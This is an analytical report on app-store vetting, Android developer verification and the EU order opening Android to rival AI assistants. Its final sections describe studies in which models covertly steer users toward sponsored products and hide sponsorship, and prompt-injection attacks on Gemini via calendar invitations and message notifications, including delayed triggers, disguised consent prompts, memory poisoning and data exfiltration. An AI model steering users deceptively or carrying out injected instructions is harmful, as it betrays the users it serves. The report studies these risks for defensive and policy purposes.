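It is hard to tell how much of any difference is due to vetting. Developers whom Google rejects go to other stores, which raises the rate there even if those stores check apps just as well. Users' choices also affect the rate. Some sideload because they want pirated games or tools that Google forbids, and Kotzias and colleagues suspect that some people who installed files by hand knowingly chose apps that antivirus programs flag. If ordinary users started to buy ordinary apps from a second well-run store, the record of today's sideloaders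 would probably overstate the risk to these new users. It could instead understate the risk if the larger number of inexperienced users attracted more criminals. The sample came from a security company's customers and contained relatively few phones in China, Indonesia and Nigeria.

Google has reported increasingly large differences in malware between Google Play and other sources. In its security report for 2018, Google found potentially harmful apps on 0.08% of devices that used only Google Play, and on eight times that share, still well under 1%, of devices that also installed apps from elsewhere. In 2025, Google vice president Suzanne Frey wrote of "over 50 times more malware" from internet-sideloaded sources than on Google Play, according to iTnews' *Google tightens Android developer verification*. By March 2026, Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) gave the figure as "over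 90 times".

These figures don't form a trend because the 2018 report counted affected devices, while Google did not explain in its 2026 post whether it counted apps, installations or devices, or whether "sideloaded sources" include established stores such as Samsung's. A narrow definition of malware would also widen the gap, since much of what Kotzias and colleagues found was advertising software. The direction of the gap is credible because every comparison found the same one, but the number 90 is not much use until Google publishes its method.

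Malware reaches many people through Google Play itself. The security company Zscaler identified 239 malicious apps there, with 42 million downloads between June 2024 and May 2025, an average of about 176,000 each. Google's real-time scanning found more than 27 million new malicious apps outside Google Play in 2025, so the official store has far fewer, but each one there can reach a very large audience. Android Authority (2026) criticised Google for adding obstacles to sideloading while millions of users encountered malware through the official store.

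### What happened after the EU opened the iPhone

The iPhone went from one app store to several on a known date, but it is a less clean test than that date suggests because Apple kept some control over both price and vetting. Every app still had to pass Apple's notarisation. Under the new terms, developers of very widely installed apps also owed Apple a Core Technology Fee of €0.50 for each first annual install, including installs from other companies' stores.

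The European Commission opened a case about these terms in June 2024. In its preliminary findings of April 2025, it criticised both the burdensome installation steps and the terms, which it said discouraged developers from using other channels (Eunews, 2025). The software company MacPaw planned to close its app store, Setapp Mobile, on 16 February 2026 and blamed complex business terms, according to *Apple Accuses European Commission of 'Political Delay Tactics' Over App Store Changes* (2026). Apple blamed the Commission, saying it had not answered a compliance plan that Apple submitted in October 2025.

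The Commission had left notarisation, which was not the focus of the case, open for possible later investigation. In a complaint published by ARTICLE 19, the German civil rights organisation Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025) asked the Commission to begin that investigation.

In August 2026 the two sides reached an understanding. Apple (2026) announced that from 1 October a 5% commission on digital sales would replace the per-install fee for apps distributed outside its store. It also eased the requirements for running a store or distributing apps from a website. A company can qualify by, for example, being listed on a stock exchange, having funding from an established venture capital firm or passing a financial audit. These conditions help to establish that a company is real and can be held to account, but they do not test whether it can recognise malware.

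*Apple changes app distribution terms to end EU fight over DMA compliance* (Crofts, 2026) reports that the Commission "welcomed" the change and said it would monitor how Apple carried it out. Wolters Kluwer's *Progress at the Expense of Accountability* objects that a settlement without a formal decision leaves developers nothing to challenge in court. It also takes the announcement to mean that Apple will stop notarising apps in other stores, but Apple's text keeps notarisation for "every alternatively distributed app".

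Apple defended this by warning that a criminal distributing apps from a website could harm users for a long time before anyone noticed. Two and a half years after the opening, Apple gave no count of malicious apps or harmed users to support the warning. That weakens its case, but it does not show that an iPhone would be safe without Apple's checks. Apple kept checking the apps, and the other stores had little chance to grow. The European experience therefore tested competition between stores under Apple's vetting, and it provides hardly any evidence about vetting by someone else.

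### Google's identity check for sideloaded apps

Google is moving towards a similar position on Android, where it will verify the identity of developers, including those who never use its store. Users will no longer be able to install apps from unregistered developers in the normal way on certified Android devices. Google's *Understanding Android developer verification* explains the policy as a response to app scams, "often from repeat perpetrators". A criminal can now return under a new name soon after Google blocks an app. Registration will make this harder, but it does not assess what the app does.

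The rules took effect in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand on 30 September 2026 (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). Google had said in March that they would apply to every app on certified devices in those countries. By June, *Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2026) had limited the first phase to seven stores, including Google Play and those of Samsung, Xiaomi and Oppo. The worldwide extension begins with the same seven in January 2027. The check will spread over several months to every source of apps, including sideloaded files and collections of open-source software (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android developer verification will reach every install source*), so much of the sideloading that Google described as so dangerous will be covered last.

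Pogorelec reports that registered apps already account for over 99% of Android installations, so most users will notice little change. The figure doesn't measure how much of the malware problem is under control, because criminals can register too. In 2019, most unwanted installs came from Google Play, where every developer already needed an account with Google.

Users will still be able to install unregistered apps. Those with a computer can use Android Debug Bridge, a developer tool. Otherwise, according to Android Authority, they must switch on developer mode, confirm that nobody is coaching them, restart the phone and wait 24 hours before allowing the installation. Simons (2026) confirms in *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January* that the wait will apply worldwide. The delay should hinder a telephone scammer, who would have to keep a victim frightened for a whole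 day, and the restart ends the call. The delay does much less against a patient fraudster or an app that the user really wants.

Keep Android Open, a campaign against the scheme, objects that developers will have to pay Google, accept its terms, hand over government identification and list their apps even if they never use its store. It argues that nobody will be able to share an app with friends without asking Google first. Google has met part of this objection by letting students and hobbyists share apps with up to 50 devices without a fee or an identity document. It originally announced a limit of 20. The rest of the objection stands, because a company that competes with Google will depend on Google's register to reach ordinary users, whether or not it uses Google's store.

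After two months in seven established stores, it is too early to tell whether verification reduces fraud.

### Malicious add-ons for agents

AI agents already have app stores of a kind. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant agent that became very popular in early 2026. Its users extend it with "skills", which are mainly written instructions for doing a task, sometimes with a script attached. Anyone can upload a skill to ClawHub, the public registry.

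ClawHub began with almost no vetting. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on agent skills, it had no automated scanning and did not require authors to sign their uploads. A malicious skill could run code with all of the agent's permissions and reach passwords and cryptocurrency wallets on the user's computer. In February 2026 the security company Koi reported 341 malicious skills, in a report cited in *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026). According to *SkillSieve* (2026), Oliveira and colleagues at the security company Trend Micro described skills that same month that spread Atomic, a program that steals data from Macs. OpenClaw then arranged for VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of many antivirus programs, to scan skills and rescan them daily, though OpenClaw called this "not a silver bullet".

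The share of skills that are malicious is much less clear. ClawHub had 33,399 listings on 20 March, and 341 malicious skills would be 1% of those. The registry was smaller in February, so the share was higher then. *SoK* gives a malicious rate of 36.8%, far higher than the other counts suggest.

Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, show how such a gap can arise. They copied the whole registry on 22 June 2026, when it had 65,175 listings, and compared the results of ClawHub's three scanners. One used a language model, one looked for suspicious patterns in the files, and the third was VirusTotal. All three had produced a clear result for 61,990 skills. The language-model scanner flagged 37% of them, but it labelled only one "malicious" and the rest "suspicious". VirusTotal labelled 210 malicious, or about 0.3%. Counting every skill flagged by the language-model scanner as malware therefore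 gives a rate about a hundred times higher than counting only VirusTotal's malicious verdicts.

The scanners disagreed about 23,702 skills, and all three flagged only 446. To find out which scanner was right, two experienced annotators examined 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. They flagged any skill that clearly warranted a closer look by a person, so their flags also cover much that is not malware. The language-model scanner caught 61% of the skills the annotators flagged, VirusTotal 25% and the pattern scanner 22%. The annotators also flagged 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. The sample came from only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to an older archive, so these percentages may not hold for the whole registry.

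Users had not filled the gap, as about 78% of the listings had neither a star nor a comment. Of the listings with readable text, 85% contained signs of privileged actions such as running commands or using the network. Skills often need such actions to be useful, so this does not mean that 85% were dangerous. During the study, outside researchers also lost access to the public archive of skill files and to the text of comments, which the registry stopped showing.

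### Which parts of app vetting work for agents

Identity checks can be applied to agents with little change, because a criminal offering a fake assistant has the same reasons to hide as one offering a fake banking app. However, these checks don't show whether an agent is vulnerable to prompt injection.

Scanning and notarisation lose more of their value. When an assistant's model runs on the provider's servers, the file on the phone is often the least important part. Apple's ban on downloading executable code would not stop the provider from replacing that model, since the phone receives only text and commands. A scan of the ChatGPT app can show that it contains no known malware. But examiners would have to test the agent itself repeatedly to find out whether it would follow instructions in a calendar invitation to forward the user's mail, and they would have to repeat those tests when the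 model changes.

Add-ons make the approved product even less stable. *VeriGrey* (2026), a paper on testing agents, reports that the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub lets an OpenClaw agent search for and install more skills on its own. An agent that has passed review may therefore gain abilities that no reviewer has examined. The paper also notes that existing scanners assess individual skills, not the agent that uses them. An agent with one skill that reads email and another that posts to a website can publish the user's inbox, though each skill may be harmless on its own.

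Monitoring on the phone remains useful but has to detect different things. Play Protect recognises bad apps by their code or by tricks such as a hidden icon. A hijacked assistant keeps its code and icon but acts differently. For example, it might email an address that has nothing to do with the user's request, so the monitor needs access to both the request and the agent's actions.

Suspending an assistant is the equivalent of removing an app, but it can be more precise, because the platform owner can withdraw access to the screen and leave the chat function working. Vetting may also be more thorough. Google handles millions of apps and can give most of them only brief human attention, but far fewer companies are likely to ask for an assistant's deepest access to a phone, so examiners could spend weeks on each.

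## What Android must open to rival assistants

The European Commission's decision of 16 July 2026 requires Google to share 11 Android functions with rival assistants. Google may require certification for five of them. The other six need no certification and include access to live data from the microphone, camera and screen.

### The case so far

The European Commission opened case DMA.100220 on 27 January 2026. On 27 April it sent Google its preliminary findings and published draft measures. The Commission's *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* (2026) asked AI companies and phone makers whether the measures would work, whether anything was missing and whether Google could meet the deadlines. The final decision came 11 days before the legal time limit.

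On the same day, the Commission ordered Google to share anonymised search data with rival search engines, including AI chatbots that search the web. That order is based on a different duty, Article 6(11) of the DMA. News reports often treat the two decisions as one, because the Commission announced them jointly and Google appealed against both.

The Commission published the 32-page Android measures straight away, but not the reasoning behind them. The reasoning for the search decision runs to more than 300 pages, according to PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries*. The Android reasoning does not seem to have been published yet, so outsiders sometimes have to guess why Google must do what the measures require.

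News outlets reported on 29 September that Google had appealed to the EU's General Court. Oliver Bethell, Google's senior director for competition, said that the decisions would "weaken vital security protections on Android", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*. An appeal does not suspend a decision unless the court orders a suspension. Google has asked for one, but apparently only for the search data. A Google spokesperson told reporters that interim measures are for cases with a risk of serious harm, and named only Article 6(11), according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026).

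This doesn't show that Google considers the Android risk slight. Google has to start sharing search data in January 2027 but has until August 2027 to open Android, so it has less reason to hurry with Android. Meanwhile, it has to keep building the access it wants the court to strike down.

### Eleven features in four groups

The Commission sorts the features into four groups: invocation (ways to call up the assistant), context, actions and resources. Wolters Kluwer describes these as the stages of a loop and argues that a gap at any stage would make competition with Gemini unrealistic. The Commission says that many of the key features were available almost exclusively to Gemini and not to assistants that users had installed themselves.

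In the table, "restricted" means that Google may limit a feature to services that meet certain privacy, security and integrity standards. "Open" means that an assistant can use the feature without certification.

| Group | Feature | What Google's services already had | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press on the home button or navigation handle | Gemini and Circle to Search | Open |
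| Invocation | Always-on hotword detection | "Hey Google" | Open |
| Context | Centralised access to app data stored on the phone | AppSearch | Restricted |
| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Magic Cue | Restricted |
| Context | Ambient data | Live microphone, camera, screen and speaker data | Open |
| Actions | Structured on-device integration | App Functions | Restricted |
| Actions | Screen automation | Computer Control | Restricted |
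| Actions | System integration | Direct control of phone settings | Restricted |
| Resources | System-level on-device models | Gemini Nano | Open |
| Resources | On-device model implementation | Google's own models, run through AICore | Open |
| Resources | Background execution | Background access for Google's own apps | Open |

Analysts give other totals because the April draft listed 13 features. The Commission's final list no longer has separate entries for proactive suggestions or integration with Google's own services. Proactive suggestions now come under context-aware intelligence, and much of the integration with Google's services seems to have moved into structured on-device integration. Wolters Kluwer counts 12 because it regards the entry for Google's services as renamed rather than dropped.

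**Invocation.** A long press on the home button opens Gemini or Circle to Search, Google's tool for looking up whatever is on the screen. The shortcut also gives that service the screen's contents, which outside developers could not get on equal terms, according to Beebom's *EU could soon force Google to share its most powerful Android AI*. Users will be able to assign the shortcut to another service, for example to translate a message they are reading.

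Hotword detection lets a phone respond to a spoken phrase even when its screen is off or it is saving battery. A rival assistant will be able to register a sound model of its own phrase, so that the phone recognises "Hey ChatGPT" as it now recognises "Hey Google". Later, several assistants will be able to listen for their phrases at the same time. A user could then ask one assistant for directions and another to answer an email without changing any settings.

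**Context.** Android apps can store data on the phone in a form that other software can search. Google's services can use AppSearch to search many apps' data at once, without connecting to each one separately. A rival assistant rescheduling a meeting could also use AppSearch to find the colleague's message and a gap in the calendar. Both the app's maker and the user must choose to share the data.

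Context-aware intelligence covers help that the user hasn't asked for, such as the suggestions Google's Magic Cue makes based on what the user is doing. If the user's partner asks in a chat when the plane lands, the assistant could find the flight number in the user's email and offer it as a reply. Rival assistants will get the inputs for this, such as screen contents and location, along with processing resources and a place on the screen to show the result.

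**Actions.** In structured on-device integration, an app's maker defines tasks that an assistant may trigger, such as "send a message" or "schedule a meeting". Google must make Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Maps, YouTube, Messages and Phone available in this way. Without that requirement, Google could have opened the integration to rival assistants but left out its own apps. Other companies don't have to offer any tasks.

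Screen automation lets an assistant operate an app even if the app's maker hasn't defined any tasks. The assistant works in a separate virtual window while the user does something else on the main screen. In the Commission's example, an assistant reads a shopping list in one app and orders the items in a supermarket's app. Google had reserved the underlying tool, Computer Control, for its own services. System integration is simpler and lets an assistant change settings such as screen brightness, Bluetooth or "do not disturb".

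**Resources.** Some AI models are small enough to run on the phone, so they work offline and keep data on the phone. Other developers could already use Gemini Nano, Google's model of this kind, and will now be guaranteed the same performance as Google's services. They will also be able to install their own models, with the same access to hardware and background execution as Google's, and share them with other apps. Background execution lets an assistant finish a task after the user has put the phone away. Wolters Kluwer notes an exception for functions that only internal parts of the operating system can use.

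The five restricted features let an assistant search the user's apps, anticipate needs and act. Wolters Kluwer considers them almost exactly the features that would most help a rival compete. An uncertified assistant could listen to a meeting and summarise it, but it could not use Android's new channels to move the meeting to Friday. It would have to connect to the user's online calendar instead, as Dots and Muse do.

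### Rules for every feature

The general rules largely match those for Apple. Access must be free, well documented, as effective as Google's own, and without extra friction for the user. The rules apply to every Android device, including those from other manufacturers. Google must also let developers test the features before release and give them technical help.

Google is not allowed to make access depend on being the phone's default assistant. Beebom reports that Android gave only the default assistant access to AppSearch. Under that restriction, a user who wanted ChatGPT to search the phone would first have to make it the default in place of Gemini, and few people would do that just to try a rival.

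If Google adds a function to one of the 11 features, it must give rivals access at the same time as its own services. The general duty in Article 6(7) still covers new features outside the list, but Google would have no detailed instructions for them. A dispute about such a feature could restart the whole process.

The Commission left Google more freedom over the technical means than it had planned in April. According to Wolters Kluwer's comparison of the two versions of the hotword rule, the draft required Google to create or open a programming interface for registering sound models, while the final text requires only "the ability to enrol a sound model". This could help security, because Google can choose the safest way to build the function. But outsiders can test a documented interface themselves, and if the rule describes the ability only vaguely, they will find it harder to show that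 it works worse for them than for Gemini.

They will also see less of Google's progress than under the draft, which required public versions of all Google's implementation reports, including monthly ones. The final measures require Google to prepare a public version of only the final report on each feature, unless the Commission asks for others.

Google must make most of the changes in Android 18, the next major release, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It has until Android 19, or 1 August 2028 at the latest, to let several assistants listen for their hotwords at once. The draft had set deadlines in early 2027. The later deadlines give Google more time to build protections, but they also prolong Gemini's lead by several months in a market where new agents appear every few weeks.

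### The economic case for deep access and the case against

The economic argument rests on the fact that people generally carry only one phone, which economists call single-homing. Bruegel (2026) concludes that rivals need operating-system access equivalent to the gatekeeper's, and that regulation is necessary to secure it. Ordinary competition law would require a separate case for each abuse, and Bruegel notes that such cases can take a decade to produce a remedy. A rival assistant would probably lose its market in that time.

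About 60% of mobile users in Europe have an Android device, so the argument applies to a large part of the market. It is strongest for access that only the phone can provide, such as a wake word or the contents of the screen. It is weaker for email and calendars, since Muse's rapid growth shows that an agent can succeed by connecting to users' online accounts.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, goes further in its *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Its Proposed Measures for Interoperability* (2026), written about the April draft. It describes the market for assistants as thriving, and its main example is Perplexity, which persuaded Samsung to preload its apps and a spoken wake phrase on Android phones. ITIF argues that such invocation features belong to AI services, not the operating system, so the Commission should not regulate them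 in this case.

Perplexity got onto Android phones through a contract with a phone maker, which shows that Google doesn't control every way in. A start-up that can't get such a contract has to rely on users installing its app, and the Commission found that assistants in this position are at a disadvantage. A deal that covers only next year's models also wouldn't help someone who already owns a phone.

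ITIF also expects that supporting several assistants' hotwords at once will be commercially impractical, because it would need extensive permissions and changes by each manufacturer, which would raise costs. The Commission answers that the rule covers only phones that already have the necessary chip, and that Google may not shift the work to manufacturers. The rule therefore doesn't require more expensive hardware, but manufacturers that customise Android may still face some costs, because they must make sure their changes don't interfere with outside assistants.

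The objection about incentives is harder to answer. ITIF warns that the measures would discourage innovation across Android and amount to "de facto public utility regulation". If Google must give competitors each new function free on the day Gemini gets it, Google earns less from inventing it. Google still gains if the function makes Android phones more attractive than iPhones, but it loses Gemini's head start over other assistants.

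Google could also comply by taking functions away from Gemini. Daring Fireball's *The European Commission Ruled Months Ago That Google’s Integration of Gemini* (2026), a blog post from June, argues that withdrawing Gemini's integration from the EU would be the easiest way to give everyone equal access. The post cites Apple's decision not to ship its new Siri AI in the EU with iOS 27. Google would lose more than Apple did, because many Europeans already use Gemini on their phones. Still, a rule of equal treatment can't force a company to offer a function to anyone, and European users would also lose out if Google withdrew it.

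Apple (2026) raised a legal objection in its submission on the draft, accusing the Commission of extending interoperability beyond the ways a gatekeeper uses its own features. If Google used the live microphone only for translation, then on Apple's view a rival could presumably demand it for translation but not for taking meeting notes. The Commission had already rejected any such limit in Apple's own case, so Apple was also defending itself. The issue also matters for safety, because a feature that is harmless in Google's one product may be riskier in products that nobody has designed yet.

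### Live microphone, camera and screen data

The Commission uses "ambient data" to mean a continuous, real-time stream from the phone's microphone, camera, screen and speakers. An assistant could use it to alert a deaf user to a doorbell, guide someone through a form on the screen or identify an object in front of the camera. The stream can also contain a banking password as the user types it, or the voices of people in the room who have not consented.

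In its public explanation, the Commission gives no separate reason for leaving this feature open. Its general position is that restrictions are for "exceptional circumstances" and that users decide, through consent, which assistants may use which features. Android apps can already ask for the microphone and the camera, so the Commission may have seen access to ambient data as an extension of those permissions. It may also have thought that an assistant that only watches and listens can do less harm than one that acts.

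Neither explanation fits the rest of the list very well. The Commission restricted centralised access to app data, which also involves only reading. It also restricted context-aware intelligence, although screen contents are among its main inputs. An assistant that failed certification could still ask the user for access to the live screen as ambient data, analyse the stream with its own on-device model and keep running in the background, because all three features are open. Unless the detailed measures prevent such combinations, an uncertified provider could rebuild much of what the restriction is meant to control.

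Google's objection concerns who checks the assistant before it gets this access. Google's *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* says that assistants already use Android's capabilities safely because phone makers help to vet them. It argues that the ruling would give outside apps "sensitive and powerful device permissions without these safeguards". Google calls Android already open yet describes the order to open it as dangerous because, by "open", it means open to assistants that a phone maker has chosen.

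The complaint is exaggerated as a description of the whole decision, because Google may require certification for the five restricted features. It is largely accurate for ambient data, since no phone maker, certifier or public authority has to examine an assistant before a user lets it listen. The poor record of preinstalled apps gives reason to doubt that the existing vetting is as good as Google suggests, although an AI assistant probably gets closer scrutiny than an advertising app.

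The search-data decision makes the Commission's choice look stranger. Under that decision, Google may assess, before sharing anything, whether a recipient poses serious cyber security or data protection risks, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). PPC Land lists grounds for refusal that include EU sanctions, control by a hostile foreign state and the lack of any record as a credible company. A company may therefore have to pass a background check to receive anonymised searches, but not to receive live sound from somebody's kitchen. The best defence of this difference is consent, because a phone's owner chooses the assistant, whereas people whose searches Google shares have not chosen the recipient. That defence does not cover other people in the kitchen, who have not chosen the assistant.

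Before the draft came out, *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), a critical briefing from EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, proposed a different division. All assistants would have had app-level access, but deep system access would have required certification under the Cyber Resilience Act. A continuous feed from the phone's sensors would most naturally have belonged in the tier requiring certification. The July decision also has two tiers, but with its own certification scheme.

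Ambient data has some protection. Third parties get it "under the same conditions for user consent and awareness as apply to Google", so a rival isn't allowed to listen secretly if Gemini has to show that it is listening. The GDPR applies to whatever the provider does with the recordings, including the voices of bystanders, but data protection authorities usually step in only after something has gone wrong, and fines do little to deter fraudsters they can't find. Play Protect can block an app it recognises as malware, but it can't monitor the data once it reaches the provider's servers.

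Google also keeps the integrity exception in Article 6(7), though it is unclear whether this covers a spying app that leaves Android itself intact. It would be safer to tighten the conditions for all assistants. If Google thinks continuous listening is too dangerous without a permanent on-screen warning and a weekly request for consent, it can introduce both, provided that Gemini follows the same rules.

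## How an assistant with deep access can cause harm

Researchers have shown in detail how an attacker can hijack an honest assistant, and two of the best-documented cases involve Google's Gemini. The evidence about agents that steer their users or exceed their instructions comes mainly from simulations. The closest precedent for fraud is an older Android permission that scammers already abuse.

### Why hidden instructions work

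A language model receives everything as one sequence of text. When a user asks an assistant to move a meeting, the software around the model combines the provider's standing instructions, the user's request and whatever the assistant fetches, such as emails and calendar entries. The model continues that sequence and may write a command to a tool, for example to delete an event. Developers can mark where an email begins and ends, but the marks are also text that an attacker can imitate. Training a model to give the user's words priority makes it less likely to follow instructions in an email, but doesn't rule it out.

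Android's sandbox identifies each app by a user ID that the app can't change through anything it writes, but the assistant's model has no comparable way of verifying who wrote each sentence it reads. Deleting every instruction from incoming text wouldn't help much, because ordinary emails often contain legitimate ones. If a colleague writes "please send me the new time", the user probably wants the assistant to send it.

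Indirect prompt injection is most dangerous when an assistant has private data, text written by outsiders and the power to act. The attacker needs the outsiders' text to give the assistant instructions. A hijacked assistant has little to leak if it has no private data, and if it can't act, it can mislead its user but can't send data to anyone else. Even opening a web page counts as acting, because the address can carry data to the site's owner.

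To reschedule a meeting, an assistant needs access to private data, text written by outsiders and the power to act. Among Android's restricted features, centralised access to app data provides the first two, since other people wrote many of the messages on a phone. Screen automation and structured integration provide the power to act. But an uncertified assistant that watches the live screen also sees private data and outsiders' text, and it can send data out over an ordinary internet connection.

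### One calendar invitation, from reading to acting

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked their own accounts on the public versions of Gemini. In these versions, a central model planned each task and passed the steps to specialised agents for the calendar, email, smart-home devices and the phone's apps. Each agent then returned its output to the central model.

The attack begins with a meeting invitation whose title contains instructions for Gemini. The attacker needs only the victim's email address to send it, although the victim's calendar settings determine whether a stranger's invitation appears automatically. Nothing happens until the victim asks Gemini about the week's events. The calendar agent then fetches the titles and returns them to the central model, so the attacker's words enter the same conversation as the victim's question.

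Google had tried to prevent a calendar entry from operating the victim's windows by not letting the calendar agent start other agents. But the central model could start any agent, and it had read the entry's title. The hidden instructions told it to wait for the victim's next ordinary reply before acting, which made the action look like a response to the victim.

When the victim thanked Gemini for reading out the events, Gemini opened the windows. In another version, it opened a web address containing the titles of six meetings, which sent the titles to a server that recorded the request. In a third, it started Zoom and streamed video of the victim. The attack did not depend on a flaw in the browser or in Zoom, since both were carrying out commands from Gemini, an authorised program that served as the confused deputy.

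The paper describes 14 scenarios, not all of which are new experiments. The planted disinformation scenario relies on an earlier blog post, and the paper presents a worm that spreads from inbox to inbox as something attackers could build. Nassi and colleagues rated ten of the scenarios as high risk or worse, using a method adapted from car security. These ratings combine judgements about damage and difficulty, so they don't measure how often real attackers would succeed.

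Google learned of the attacks in February 2025. By late June it said it had added more user confirmations, stricter handling of web addresses and classifiers to detect injected instructions. Nassi and colleagues estimated that a full set of protections would reduce the risks to between very low and medium, assuming that an attacker would then need significant AI expertise, a cluster of powerful processors and perhaps months of preparation. This assessment soon looked optimistic, although Google's protections were not exactly the ones they had assumed.

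### The attack through message notifications

On 17 August 2025, less than two months after Google's statement, one of the three researchers, Or Yair, reported a way around the new protections. SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026) describes his work for that security company, in which he used message notifications instead of calendar invitations. Gemini can read and reply to a phone's notifications, as Google's *Control your Android mobile device & apps with Utilities* explains, so anyone who can message the user on WhatsApp, Slack, Signal or by SMS can give Gemini text to read without installing anything on the phone.

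Yair could make Gemini announce a message that nobody had sent. In one demonstration, Gemini told the user that a manager wanted research documents uploaded to a particular folder. The attacker didn't need to know the manager's name, because Gemini could take a real sender's name from the waiting notifications. People often have notifications read aloud when they can't look at the phone, such as while driving, so they can't easily check whether a message is real.

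Yair also regained most of the powers that Google had tried to remove. Gemini again operated windows, lights and a boiler, opened web pages that revealed the victim's approximate location, and started a Zoom video stream. It also stored a false fact in its long-term memory and created a recurring task to read the user's recent messages every evening, effects that were both new and lasting. The memory is tied to the user's Google account, so an attack on the phone could also affect Gemini on a tablet or a smart speaker.

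Yair's way around Google's protections shows that a confirmation protects users only if they know what they are confirming. Gemini now refused every attempt to use the old delayed instruction, and Yair inferred that a new check compared the user's latest reply with Gemini's latest question. He therefore made Gemini display a permission request in a form the user was unlikely to notice or understand, next to a harmless question that the user did understand. When the user said yes to the harmless question, the check accepted the reply as consent to open the windows.

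Google confirmed on 14 November 2025, 89 days after the report, that an improved classifier stopped the attacks. The Hacker News (2026) found no evidence that anyone had used the technique against real victims. The underlying design remains, however, and SafeBreach argues that as long as one model receives both the system's instructions and outside text, an attacker only has to appear legitimate enough. As a security company, SafeBreach has a commercial reason to stress such dangers, but the history supports its argument, because a researcher soon got past Google's repair to Gemini using messages in ordinary language.

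Kleidermacher and Liderman warn that an insecure agent with deep access can become "the primary attack vector" if neither the operating system's owner nor the device maker has vetted it. Gemini was vulnerable even though it came from the operating system's owner, which weakens the assumption that the platform owner's assistant is a safe standard for judging the others. Yair tested only Gemini, so the results don't show that ChatGPT or Claude would have resisted better with the same access.

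Google had a reward programme that accepted the report, engineers to work on it and a way to get the fix to users. A small provider may have none of these, so it would be reasonable to require them from any company that wants deep access. Google would find it much harder to justify requiring complete immunity to prompt injection, because Gemini would fail that test too. A certificate issued to Gemini in July 2025 would also have been out of date by August, even if the examiners had measured its resistance well.

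### Agents that steer their users

A provider can also deliberately turn an assistant against its user's interests, for example by taking money from sellers. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as simulated travel agents. Each model could recommend a cheap flight or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. Its standing instructions encouraged it to favour the sponsors but left the choice to the model. Each model completed 100 trials for every combination of reasoning setting and user type.

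Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it to apparently wealthy users 64% of the time and to poorer ones 49%. Although Claude 4.5 Opus had the lowest rate of these four, it failed to disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time when it suggested a sponsored alternative to a user who had already chosen a flight.

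These models have since been superseded, but others show the same effect. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on ten open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 47% of trials on average. When a user in financial distress asked for help, the open-weight models promoted payday lenders in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. The payday lender counts come from a keyword search, so they may include a few replies that mentioned a lender only to warn against it.

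Maier and colleagues also found that when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open-weight models and from 53% to zero for the OpenAI ones. This simple defence helps people who use a chatbot for advice and then choose for themselves, but it is less useful to someone who tells an agent to book a flight and never looks at the alternatives.

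The flight experiments had no human customers, but Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) recruited 2,012 frequent ebook readers for *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. Each reader chose a Kindle book to receive. The researchers had randomly labelled a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, and they promoted those books in five ways.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Readers who chose one | Detection score |
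|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books placed high | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books placed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a reader identified as promoted that really were sponsored. Readers who noticed no bias scored zero. Persuasion in conversation had a much stronger effect than a good position in a list. The labels helped people spot promotion, but the fall in sponsored choices, from 61.2% to 55.5%, was not statistically significant. A rule that only requires an assistant to label its advertising might therefore achieve little.

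It is less clear that the readers were worse off. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) cautions that people can choose a sponsored product without being harmed by it. Salvi and colleagues assigned sponsorship at random, so the sponsored books were on average as good as the rest. Readers could also swap their book for $1, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as the others. Once they learned of the promotion, the share who kept it fell by about five percentage points. The flight experiment is clearer evidence of potential harm, because the user would pay almost double for a similar journey.

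A seller or marketplace can also influence the agent itself. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found in experiments that shopping agents were less likely to choose a product tagged "Sponsored" and much more likely to choose one tagged "Overall Pick". A marketplace that gives its own products the "Overall Pick" tag could therefore steer purchases without the assistant's provider knowing. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) notes that influence is even less visible when it acts through the agent's choice of tool, such as Expedia or Booking.com, because that choice limits the offers before the user sees any.

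The evidence from deployed products is weaker. For *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,536 answers to product questions from ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews. When ChatGPT recommended products, it expressed a personal preference in 79% of answers, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. The recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated the question. These figures do not indicate that any seller had paid, but users may give such a preference more weight than it deserves.

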